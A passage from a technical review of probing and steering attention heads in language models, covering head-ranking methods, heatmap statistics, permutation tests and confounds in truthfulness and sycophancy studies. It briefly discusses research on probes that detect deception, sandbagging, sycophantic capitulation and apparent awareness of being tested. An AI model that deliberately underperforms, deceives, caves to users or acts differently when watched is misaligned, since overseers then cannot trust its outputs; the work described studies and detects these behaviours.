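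Adding random directions to attention heads, as a partial control, raised the sycophancy rate to 45.1% on Gemma and lowered it to 42.7% on Llama, a third of the reduction achieved with the probe direction. The comparison did not include random heads. The settings that worked best on TruthfulQA also reduced the sycophancy rate on other benchmarks. On MMLU, it fell by 7.6 percentage points for Gemma and 5.1 for Llama. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, it fell by 0.9 and 6.7 points, respectively.

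### Ranking with non-linear probes

A linear probe can miss information that a head stores in a more complicated form. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) therefore ranked heads with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. They also averaged each head's outputs over the last four tokens for the probes and the last six for the steering direction. They used the network only to choose the heads, and still steered by adding a fixed vector.

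They measured MC1, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, for a LLaMA-2-7B chat model:

| Probe | Tokens | MC1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 33.54% | 0 |
| Linear (ITI) | Last | 36.35% | 0.40 |
| Non-linear | Last | 40.75% | 1.40 |
| Linear | Several | 42.96% | 0.25 |
| Non-linear | Several | 50.19% | 0.43 |

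Hoscilowicz and colleagues report a relative improvement over ITI of just over 16%, but their scores imply 38%. Using several tokens helped more than the non-linear probe did. Using several tokens changes both the ranking and the steering direction, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. But when they varied the token counts for the probes and the steering direction independently, the count used for the probes had the stronger effect. This suggests that a better ranking improves steering, at least in the one model they tested.

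The non-linear probes also found truth-related information in many more heads than linear ones did, especially in the first six layers. Genadi and colleagues saw a similar spread with non-linear sycophancy probes, but their steering results went the other way. After a challenge, Gemma-3 was correct on 36.0% of questions without steering, 45.7% with linear probes and 32.9% with non-linear ones. (The heading of their table calls these figures sycophancy rates, but the column names and the discussion fit accuracies.)

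The two experiments used non-linear probes differently. Genadi and colleagues took their steering direction from the weights of the probe's final layer. Those weights apply to the probe's hidden units, not to the head's output, so there is little reason to expect them to be a meaningful direction for the head. The poor result may be due to the direction rather than the choice of heads.

Better detection can also leave steering performance almost unchanged. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), which steers models towards correct reasoning, replaced linear probes with more expressive ones that use attention to combine tokens. Detection accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B rose from about 78% to 84%, but the share of problems the steered model solved went from 82.9% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 74.8% to 75.0% on MATH500, a harder set. The method uses probes to locate the relevant features but calculates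 its steering vectors in a separate step, so more accurate probes don't necessarily produce better vectors.

### Ranking with quantised autoencoders

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, replaced the linear probe with a longer procedure that ends in an AUROC for each head:

1. A small network compresses the head output and cuts the result into eight segments.
2. It replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 learned vectors, so that eight code numbers describe the head output.
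3. Training rewards codes from which a second network can rebuild the head output, and also draws together examples with the same label.
4. Two sequence models learn which code sequences are typical of true and of false answers.
5. The score of a new example is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it.
6. The AUROC of these scores on validation examples becomes the head's score.

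They then steered the top heads along the mean-difference direction and reduced $\alpha$ for each head in proportion to its AUROC. Training took about 50 seconds per head, or roughly 14 hours for the 1,024 heads of a 7B LLaMA model if done one head at a time.

Most of the largest gain over ITI that *REAL* reports, 81.5%, comes from the harm that ITI did to the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MC1 was 40.21% without steering, 24.48% with ITI and 44.43% with *REAL*, so *REAL* gained 4.2 percentage points over no steering.

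A more informative comparison used the same steering strength for all heads and varied only how Llama2-7B-Chat's heads were ranked. Without steering, the model's MC1 was 28.52%.

| Heads altered | Linear probes (ITI) | *REAL* scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.25% | 30.88% |
| 5 | 30.70% | 37.13% |
| 10 | 31.44% | 37.62% |
| 15 | 30.09% | 36.20% |
| 100 | 25.18% | 29.07% |
| 1,024 (all) | 17.82% | 17.82% |

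The two columns are equal in the last row because every head is included. With any smaller number of heads, the *REAL* selection did better, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters and that ranking heads by linear probe accuracy doesn't always identify the best ones.

How much the choice of ranking matters depends on the intervention strength. With 48 heads and $\alpha = 10$, the two rankings scored almost the same, 35.15% and 35.27%. At $\alpha = 20$, the linear ranking fell to 26.09% while *REAL* rose to 38.14%. The main advantage of the *REAL* heads was that they allowed a stronger intervention before the model's answers got worse.

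Head choice mattered much less when the added vectors were trained. LoFiT, a fine-tuning method, trains its vectors on preferred answers. On Llama2-7B, switching to heads ranked by *REAL* raised LoFiT's MC1 from 58.14% to 59.61%, and ITI's from 32.90% to 39.29%. Both LoFiT scores are far above both ITI scores, so the quality of the vectors mattered more than the ranking on this model.

### Heads at chance

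*IDEEA* gives an explicit reason for leaving low-ranked heads alone. If a head's probe performs at chance, the head's steering vector is noise unrelated to the concept, and adding it makes the model worse without changing the behaviour.

When a head's average activations on true and false examples barely differ, the difference between them mostly reflects which examples were in the sample. Scaling that difference to length one discards its size, so the head still receives a shift of $\alpha$ standard deviations, the same number as the best head.

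*IDEEA* has no experiment that isolates the effect of chance-level heads. Li and colleagues' results suggest that including a few such heads would do little harm, since random vectors in their top heads left the score almost unchanged. Noise in hundreds of heads at once could do more harm, which may partly explain why shifting all heads worked less well.

*IDEEA* also tested ITI on six models, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 6. The true\*informative score rose by 16.2% on average relative to no steering, but the results varied widely. Gemma2-9B rose from 0.585 to 0.770 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.706 to 0.752, while Llama2-7B fell from 0.567 to 0.509. Zhan and colleagues had suggested that ITI fails on Qwen because its heads share keys and values in groups. The improvement on Qwen in *IDEEA* counts against this, although the two studies used different measures. An $\alpha$ that was too high for Qwen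 could also explain the failure.

On Llama2-7B, the steered model was slightly more truthful, but the share of uninformative answers rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. *IDEEA* attributes this to refusals such as "I have no comment", but it also reports that refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%, so other uninformative answers must have become more common.

*IDEEA* keeps the probe ranking but changes the direction. It sorts each head's true and false outputs into clusters, pairs every false cluster with a true one, and uses the vector between each pair as a possible direction. One version picks the direction that belongs to the cluster nearest to the head's current output, so the intervention depends on the text. On Llama2-7B, this version and ITI both did best with 32 heads and $\alpha = 2$, scoring 0.727 with the clustered directions and 0.509 with the single mean difference, respectively. Intervening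 on the same heads can therefore help or hurt a model, depending on the vectors added.

### What the recipe assumes

Going from labelled examples to a ranking, and from a ranking to a change in behaviour, relies on five assumptions:

1. The labels capture the behaviour. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions and not every sense of "truth". Even closely related labels can lead to different interventions. When Genadi and colleagues compared probes for truthfulness and sycophancy in Gemma-3, the two sets of top 32 heads had about a third of their members in common, and the directions pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness made the answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate unchanged.

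2. The ranking is stable. In *IDEEA*, the accuracies of Llama2-7B's heads on training and validation data agreed closely. But the top 48 heads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct according to Zhan and colleagues had very little overlap with the top 48 according to linear probes. A ranking can be consistent across examples and still depend heavily on the scoring method.

3. The model uses the information that the probe reads. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for improving reasoning, starts from the opposite observation. Truthfulness and honesty can be decoded from several heads, but only a small subset of these heads change the model's answer when altered.

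4. The model responds to the added direction. If steering fails, the head may be irrelevant, or the vector may be wrong for a head that does matter. A single failed edit can't distinguish between the two.

5. Scores for single heads are enough to choose a set. A probe ranking doesn't take account of overlap, so ten heads that carry the same information can all rank near the top, while a head that matters only in combination with another ranks low. The heads also affect one another during the intervention. As *IDEEA* points out, shifting a head in an early layer changes what later heads receive, and their outputs drift away from the examples used to calculate their directions. Finally, the behaviour may not be concentrated in a few heads at all, as the widely spread signal in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* suggests.

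## What does a heatmap of head scores show, and how much of it is chance?

Researchers usually present head scores as a heatmap, with a row for each layer, a column for each head, and colour showing the score of each head's probe. For LLaMA-7B, the grid has 32 rows and 32 columns. Li and colleagues used validation accuracy as the score, with darker blue for higher values. They reported that many heads did no better than chance, that a small portion in each layer scored noticeably higher, and that the model processes truth-related information mostly in its early to middle layers. Genadi and colleagues interpreted their heatmap of Gemma-3 as showing a sparse set of sycophancy heads in the middle layers.

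What a reader sees in such a map depends on real differences between heads, but also on drawing choices and on luck.

### Sorting and colour

Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so a vertical stripe in a heatmap is a coincidence. Li and colleagues therefore lost little when they sorted each row by accuracy, which made it easier to see how many heads in a layer score well. But a cell's column then gives only the head's rank within its layer, so a reader can't look up a particular head or check whether the same heads stand out in a map for another behaviour or sample.

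Sorting also turns noise into a smooth pattern. If we score a layer of 32 useless heads on 100 positive and 100 negative held-out examples, their AUROCs will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. After sorting, the row fades evenly from about 0.585 at one end to 0.415 at the other. If every layer is like this, the map gets a dark edge running through all the layers, and a small portion of heads stands out in each one even though all the heads are useless.

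Chance alone doesn't explain the heatmap from Li and colleagues. Their validation set had about 1,184 question–answer pairs, so the accuracy of a useless probe would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and the best of 1,024 such probes would score about five points above the baseline. Their best head reached 83.3%. Sorting the heads by score is a bigger problem with small datasets and weak signals, where the dark edge of the map may reflect only chance.

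The colour scale can exaggerate small gaps between scores. Plotting software usually stretches the colours from the lowest value in the grid to the highest, so a map of useless heads with scores from 0.37 to 0.63 has the same contrast as a map with scores from 0.5 to 0.95. Fixing the scale at 0.5 to 1 avoids this, as does printing a second map, made from shuffled labels, on the same scale.

Blanking out every cell below a cut-off hides even more. *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on how neuroscientists draw brain maps, discusses a famous image that shows only the results above a threshold, before a statistical correction. Nothing remained after the correction, but the original study reported that in the text and not as a picture. A heatmap that colours only the top 48 heads has the same weakness, because the reader can't tell whether the 49th head scored almost as well.

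### What the map can and can't show

A heatmap can show the depth at which a label becomes readable at the chosen token. If the scores are near 0.5 in the first ten layers and then rise, a linear probe could not read the label from any single head in those layers at that token. The information may still have been present at other tokens, or readable only from several heads together.

A label may be readable at later layers than the one where the model computes it. The residual stream carries information forward, so a head in layer 20 can score well because of information that layer 12 added. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish Li and colleagues' claim that the model processes the information in certain layers.

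A heatmap can also show roughly whether high scores belong to a few heads or to many. It doesn't show whether those heads carry the same information, since two heads with an AUROC of 0.8 could make the same mistakes or different ones. On HaluEval2, Guo and colleagues found that the outputs of probes on different heads in the same layer had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the model. They also calculated an effective rank, which estimates how many independent signals the probes in a layer contain. It was 5.7 for Llama-2-7B and 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 heads per layer. A row with 20 dark cells may therefore contain only a few distinct signals.

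The heatmap also doesn't show the size of a head's contribution, because AUROC doesn't change when a head's outputs are scaled down. Researchers have to measure that size separately. The map can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads, because the scores don't measure what later layers do with a head's output.

### The best of 1,024 useless heads

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

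*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a language model. It runs 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. In a grid of layers against principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary), it colours each cell whose correlation with the sentences' sentiment is significant at the 5% level. Some cells are coloured, although according to the paper these weak correlations should disappear after a correction for the number of tests.

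The size of the problem for attention heads is easy to calculate. If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative held-out examples has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

With 100 examples of each class, the standard deviation of a useless head's AUROC is $\sqrt{201 / 120{,}000} \approx 0.041$. A single useless head scores between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time, so a score of 0.63 would look convincing if a researcher had chosen the head in advance.

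A heatmap of LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.25 on average, so the best useless head can be expected to score

$$0.5 + 3.25 \times 0.041 \approx 0.63$$

If no head carries information about the label, the highest-scoring head will still have an AUROC above 0.66 in one map out of twenty, and about seven heads will score above 0.60. If a researcher picks the top 48, nearly all of them will score 0.57 or more, with an average of about 0.585.

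More held-out examples help a great deal:

| Held-out examples per class | Standard error | Expected best of 1,024 useless heads | Exceeded in one map out of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The number of heads matters much less. LLaMA-65B has five times as many heads as LLaMA-7B, but with 100 examples per class this raises the expected best score only from 0.63 to 0.65.

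These figures assume that the heads' errors are independent, but they aren't, because all the heads process the same texts. If the errors of every pair of heads had a correlation of 0.65, the expected best score would fall from 0.63 to 0.58. The score that the best head exceeds in one map out of twenty would fall less, from 0.66 to 0.63, because correlated errors tend to raise many heads' scores in the same sample. Correlated errors can also darken a whole region of the map by chance.

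### The winner's score

Luck also inflates the scores of heads that do contain information. The top-ranked head is there partly because its activations predict the label and partly because of chance variation in the sample, so its score tends to fall on new examples.

Suppose that the heads' true AUROCs follow a normal distribution with a mean $m$ of 0.60 and a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.04, and that the standard error is also 0.04, as it is with 100 examples per class. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 0.057, and the best of 1,024 heads can be expected to measure about 0.78. The best guess at a head's true AUROC, given its measured one, is

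$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}\,(\text{measured} - m)$$

The fraction is one half in this example, so the top-scoring head has a true AUROC of about 0.69. The best head in the model has a true AUROC of about 0.73, so the top-scoring head is usually not the best one.

Scoring the top-ranked head on a fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of its AUROC, as long as the researcher doesn't choose again after seeing the result. It doesn't correct a poor choice of head, though. If another head was better, the researcher would need more ranking data to find it.

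The same bias affects comparisons between heads and the residual stream. A model with about 30 layers has hundreds or thousands of heads, so the best head is chosen from many more candidates than the best layer, and chance tends to inflate its score more. A higher score for the best head is therefore weak evidence that heads are a better place to probe than the residual stream.

### Permutation tests

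Formulas for the best useless head need assumptions about independence and about the shape of the distribution. A permutation test replaces them with a simulation:

1. Shuffle the labels, so that no head can contain real information about them.
2. Refit every head's probe to the shuffled labels and compute its held-out AUROC.
3. Record only the highest AUROC in the whole model.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times or more.
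5. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold for the real map.

Each round uses the same shuffled labels for all heads, so the simulation preserves the correlations between heads. If the labels are unrelated to the heads' activations, the chance that at least one head passes the threshold is about 5%.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ran this test on every head of eight models. They studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects. Each model answered trivia questions and then faced four kinds of objection, such as plain doubt or an appeal to an expert. They recorded activations at the last token before the model's second reply, and subtracted the average for cases where the model held firm from the average for cases where it gave in. They used only questions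 on which a model had both held firm and given in, which left 17 to 84 questions per model.

The threshold in this table is the 95th percentile of the highest AUROC over 200 shuffles.

| Model | Heads | Best head | Threshold | Heads above it | Best layer of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 | 0.632 |
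| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 | 0.655 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 | 0.710 |

In four of the eight models, no head scored higher than chance could explain, even though the best head had an AUROC between 0.645 and 0.742. The threshold for beating chance ranged from 0.649 to 0.821 across the models, so no fixed AUROC cutoff could have separated signal from chance in all of them. The best head scored higher than the best layer in every model except Llama-3.2-3B, and Aamir and Bin Adil attribute the heads' higher scores to selection.

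They also dismiss the three heads that passed in Qwen2.5-3B. The best passed by only 0.006, and the three are in layers 2, 29 and 35 of a 36-layer model, which looks more like noise than a mechanism. Testing eight models also makes a false positive more likely. If none of them contained any signal, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test is about one in three. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from only 200 shuffles, and another set could have reversed a result this close.

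The pre-registered test also required each head to beat its own threshold, the mean of its shuffled scores plus two standard deviations. This condition didn't work because some heads' shuffled scores vary so widely, and include so many extreme values, that a mean and standard deviation describe them badly. For the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold came to 0.924, higher than the 0.821 threshold for all 784 heads together. The three largest models therefore failed the pre-registered test, although each had heads above the threshold in the table. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend keeping only the test based on the highest score.

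Aamir and Bin Adil's scan doesn't reproduce the distinct set of sycophancy heads that Genadi and colleagues found. The two studies built their examples differently and read the heads at different tokens, and Aamir and Bin Adil say their data can't show which difference matters.

A threshold based on the highest score is strict because it is meant to exclude every useless head. Someone choosing 48 heads to steer may accept a few useless ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits that purpose better because it limits the expected share of useless heads among those selected.

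### Beyond luck

Passing a permutation test shows that a head's output is related to the labels, but not that the relation has anything to do with the behaviour. The first row of the heatmap offers a simple check. Heads in the first layer can only mix information about the tokens themselves, so they can't contain a decision that the model hasn't made yet. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of first-layer heads scored above their own thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the model. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that some heads were detecting the wording of the objection. Their design makes this possible, because two replies to the same question always follow different kinds of objection.

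Head scores can also be compared with those from a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe on a BERT with random weights predicts sentiment better than chance under cross-validation. This need not be luck, because a random network's activations still depend on which words a sentence contains. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a random copy and checking whether the trained network does clearly better. For probing, this removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. For a heatmap, it would give a second grid showing how much of each score comes from the architecture and the text alone.

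### Splits and shuffles grouped by question

Examples from the same question aren't independent, which affects the split, the standard error and the shuffling. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* keeps all the answer options of a question on the same side of the split. Aamir and Bin Adil went further, holding out one question at a time and scoring its replies with a direction calculated from all the other questions.

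Grouping also reduces the evidence in a test set. Suppose the 200 held-out examples are 50 questions in four wordings each, all four wordings share a label, and a useless probe's scores for them have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the AUROC is then about 2.5 times as large, and the standard error rises from 0.041 to 0.065. The best of 1,024 useless heads now has an expected AUROC of 0.71 instead of 0.63.

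Labels also have to be shuffled within groups. If some questions are harder than others, a model will give in more often on the hard ones, and a head that only detects difficulty will predict capitulation somewhat. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset also destroys their link with difficulty, so this head would beat the shuffled scores and look like a capitulation head. Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled labels only among replies to the same question. Each question then keeps its share of capitulations, so a head that only detects difficulty no longer beats the shuffled scores.

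### How stable is the ranking?

Chance will often reverse the order of two heads with similar true scores. With 100 examples per class and independent errors, a head with a true AUROC of 0.78 will score higher than one with a true AUROC of 0.80 about a third of the time. If a heatmap has hundreds of heads in that range, their ranking is unreliable.

Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring layer in a heatmap can be as accidental as the highest-scoring head. They took the best head in each layer, chose the layer whose probe separated the classes most clearly on the training data, and repeated the choice for five different training sets. The same layer was chosen all five times in only 4 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, a set of true and false statements, a different layer was chosen each time.

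Studies that select heads by methods other than linear probes show a similar range. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* compared 32 heads in LLaMA-7B by how much each improved the model's choice of answers, on five random sets of 100 TruthfulQA questions. Head 6 came first in three sets but missed the top three in one of the others. Seven heads filled the 15 top-three places, whereas chance would have produced about 12 heads. The heads therefore do differ, but 100 questions weren't enough to rank them consistently.

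In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the selected heads were identical across five random seeds in three settings without randomness. In a fourth setting, with randomness, three seeds selected eight, seven and six heads, and five heads were common to all three. The selection also depended strongly on the setting. One setting always yielded a single head, which was not among the twelve that another always yielded, so a ranking that is repeatable on one kind of input can still be wrong for another.

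*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) links the stability of head selection to the success of an intervention. It uses small trained networks to rank heads in models that process images. For CLIP, three training runs gave almost the same ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.989. For InternVL, the overlap between the heads selected in two runs fell from complete in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, and altering the selected heads had no effect. The paper suggests that an unstable selection may mean there is no small group of heads to find, although one failed case can't establish this.

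For linear probes, changing the random seed is a weaker check than changing the data. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so refitting it to the same examples gives the same ranking. A better test is to draw new examples, or resample the questions, and count how many of the top-K heads stay in the top K.

### Signals spread over many heads

A ranking may be unstable because many heads encode the label about equally well. This would explain why randomly chosen heads came within 0.7 percentage points of the top-ranked ones in HalluTracer, Guo and colleagues' detector. The result hardly varied across 50 random selections of heads, and averaging the top five heads in each layer instead of using only the best added at most 0.1 points.

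The heads' individual scores were also close together. Within a layer, the standard deviation of AUROC was 4.7% to 7.3% of the mean, depending on the model, or about 0.035 to 0.055 for a layer with a mean of 0.75. A heatmap with its colours stretched over such a narrow range would still show a few dark cells on a pale background. The scores came from training data, which narrows the gaps between weak and strong heads, so the true differences may be somewhat larger.

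*CORAL* found only a weak signal in every head of DeepSeek-7B-Chat, and it took 526 of the model's 960 heads to reach 80% of the total signal. The heads' $R^2$ scores, which measure the share of the variation in the target that a probe explains, averaged 0.022, and the highest was 0.085.

If every head had scored the same, it would have taken 768 heads, so the signal isn't perfectly even. The top 48 heads hold about three times what they would hold if it were spread evenly, but editing only those 48 leaves most of the signal untouched. *CORAL* also applied ITI to the same model, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 63.8% on CommonsenseQA and stayed the same on RACE, a reading test. This fits the idea that a spread-out signal is hard to steer by editing a few heads. It isn't a clean test, because *CORAL*'s version of ITI doesn't scale the shift by each head's standard deviation, and this changes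 how the shift is divided among the heads.

*CORAL*'s result doesn't apply directly to heatmaps of truthfulness or sycophancy. Its probes were small neural networks trained to predict only what the model's own probabilities don't already capture. That remainder may be more scattered than the model's main representation of which answer is right.

### How high does a score have to be?

A permutation test sets a minimum for calling a score real. An intervention may need more than that, and Aamir and Bin Adil tested this on three models. They used directions in the residual stream, not in the outputs of single heads. For each model, they took the best layer's direction $v$, scaled to length one, and removed it from the stream $x$ at every layer:

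$$\tilde{x} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

The model can then no longer carry any information along $v$. They measured how often it changed a correct answer to a wrong one on questions they hadn't used to find the direction.

| Model | AUROC of direction | Answers abandoned before removal | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
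| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the direction with the highest AUROC reduced the behaviour by about a quarter, and no other direction had a clear effect. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B was statistically significant, with an AUROC above the 0.580 threshold set by shuffling the labels, but removing it made no detectable difference. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the behaviour.

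The evidence for this is weak. The confidence interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the effect could be as large as in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Llama-3.1-8B rules out an effect of that size, but the model fell into repetitive loops in 13% of the test conversations, with and without the direction. The three models also differ in size and family, and either could explain why one responded and another didn't. Qwen2.5-14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but that experiment was postponed to stay within budget.

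Three models are too few to set a threshold, and Aamir and Bin Adil say they wouldn't generalise a specific number from them. A cut-off for the residual stream also wouldn't transfer to heads, because the best of 1,024 heads has had far more chances to reach 0.78 by luck than the best of 32 layers. The study also didn't remove or alter any individual head.

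## What else can a probe pick up besides the behaviour?

A head that passes a permutation test may still be detecting something other than the behaviour, because texts with different labels usually differ in length, topic or wording too. Suppose that a head's output is

$$o = b\,u + c\,t + \text{noise}$$

where $b$ is 1 if the text shows the behaviour, $c$ is 1 if the text follows a certain template, and both are otherwise 0. The vectors $u$ and $t$ are the directions in which the head encodes each. If 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones follow the template, the mean-difference direction points along $u + 0.6\,t$. A head with $u = 0$ contains nothing about the behaviour, but with little noise it still has an AUROC of 0.80. Steering it pushes the model along $t$, the template direction. A confounded label can therefore spoil both the choice of heads and the vector added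 to them.

### Surface features

Wording alone can be enough to tell most harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a probe for harmfulness may be picking up wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-layer activations to separate the two kinds of prompt, with accuracy above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

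They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With Llama-3.1-8B and the AdvBench dataset, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original prompts to 20.6% on the harmless versions, so the classifier labelled about 79% of them harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, were also classified as harmful 40% to 80% of the time. The training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so a classifier could do as well on it by learning the phrasing as by learning harmfulness. A probe on a single head could also learn the phrasing instead.

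Length is another shortcut that is easy to check. If true answers average 12 tokens and false ones 10, with a standard deviation of 4 in both classes, length alone has an AUROC of 0.64. A head that only tracks position in the text could reach that score. The AUROCs of length and of a word-count classifier, computed on the same held-out examples, are therefore more useful baselines for a heatmap than 0.5.

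A probe can also pick up a prompt's format instead of the property it is meant to detect. Some researchers have used probes to argue that language models can detect when they are being tested. But benchmark questions usually differ in format from ordinary requests, so *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a two-by-two set of datasets and rewritten prompts to partly separate format from purpose. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

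Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found similar problems in individual heads. He studied heads that three models need for simple tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers, and compared prompts that have the same answer but require different computations. Some of the strongest directions in the heads' outputs varied with surface features of the prompt.

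In one test, a head carried general context from its prompt, not the operation the prompt required. The test copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209. But copying from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338, so the first increase isn't evidence that the head carried the instruction to add.

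### Text from another writer

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA answers that the model didn't write. A head may separate true from false answers by how familiar or predictable they are, which may be unrelated to what happens inside the model before it writes a false answer of its own. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found a much lower AUROC when head probes had to predict the model's own errors.

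*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares probes trained on four kinds of text: responses a model gives naturally, responses it gives when it has an incentive to show the behaviour, responses it gives when told to show it, and text that doesn't come from the model. Probes for behaviours evident in the text generalised well. Probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) were much more sensitive to changes of domain. The paper proposes using responses given under an incentive as a test set to predict failures in real use.

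*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly trains probes on contrasting pairs of texts and on role-play, then tests them on Llama's responses in more realistic scenarios, including one about insider trading. This kind of test matters even more for an intervention than for a detector, because an intervention acts while the model is writing.

### Answers that are already in the text

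If researchers read the heads' activations after the behaviour has appeared, a probe can detect the words that reveal it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

Apologies could affect head selection in data like those of Genadi and colleagues, where they come before the switched answer in sycophantic replies. A head read after the apology could rank first because its probe detects "sorry", and steering along that probe's direction might make the model apologise less without making it keep its correct answers. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by reading activations before the reply. For data that include the reply, a researcher can compute each head's AUROC token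 by token and check whether it jumps right after a word like "sorry".

### Information that later heads pass on

A head can also score well on information that an earlier layer added to the residual stream. Suppose an early layer separates the two classes by six standard deviations along one direction at some token, and the noise is equal in all 4,096 directions. A later head with a random value matrix attends only to that token. Its output keeps 128 of the 4,096 dimensions and so, on average, 1/32 of the squared length of the class difference. The distance between the classes shrinks to $6/\sqrt{32} \approx 1.06$ standard deviations, which still gives an AUROC of 0.77. Real noise isn't equal in all directions, so the figure is only illustrative, but hundreds of heads could score well this way without computing anything about the label.

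Networks also carry information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on an encoder trained on this version still detected tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

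Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of encoder on the full dataset, accuracy was 82.5% with pretrained word vectors and 61.4% with random ones. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter at random into half of the strings. The letter had no connection to the correct answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. These encoders were much simpler than a transformer, but a language model's residual stream carries unused information to later layers even more easily.

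Retraining a large language model for every label isn't feasible, so a test of a single head has to compare the head's input with its output. A researcher can train the same probe on the token embeddings and on the residual stream entering the head's layer, at the tokens the head attends to. If either probe can already predict the label, the head's score doesn't show that the head computed it. The researcher can also replace the head's value matrix with a random one and retrain the probe to get a baseline score for that head.

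### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, their main example, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can solve this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. **Selectivity** is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

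| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

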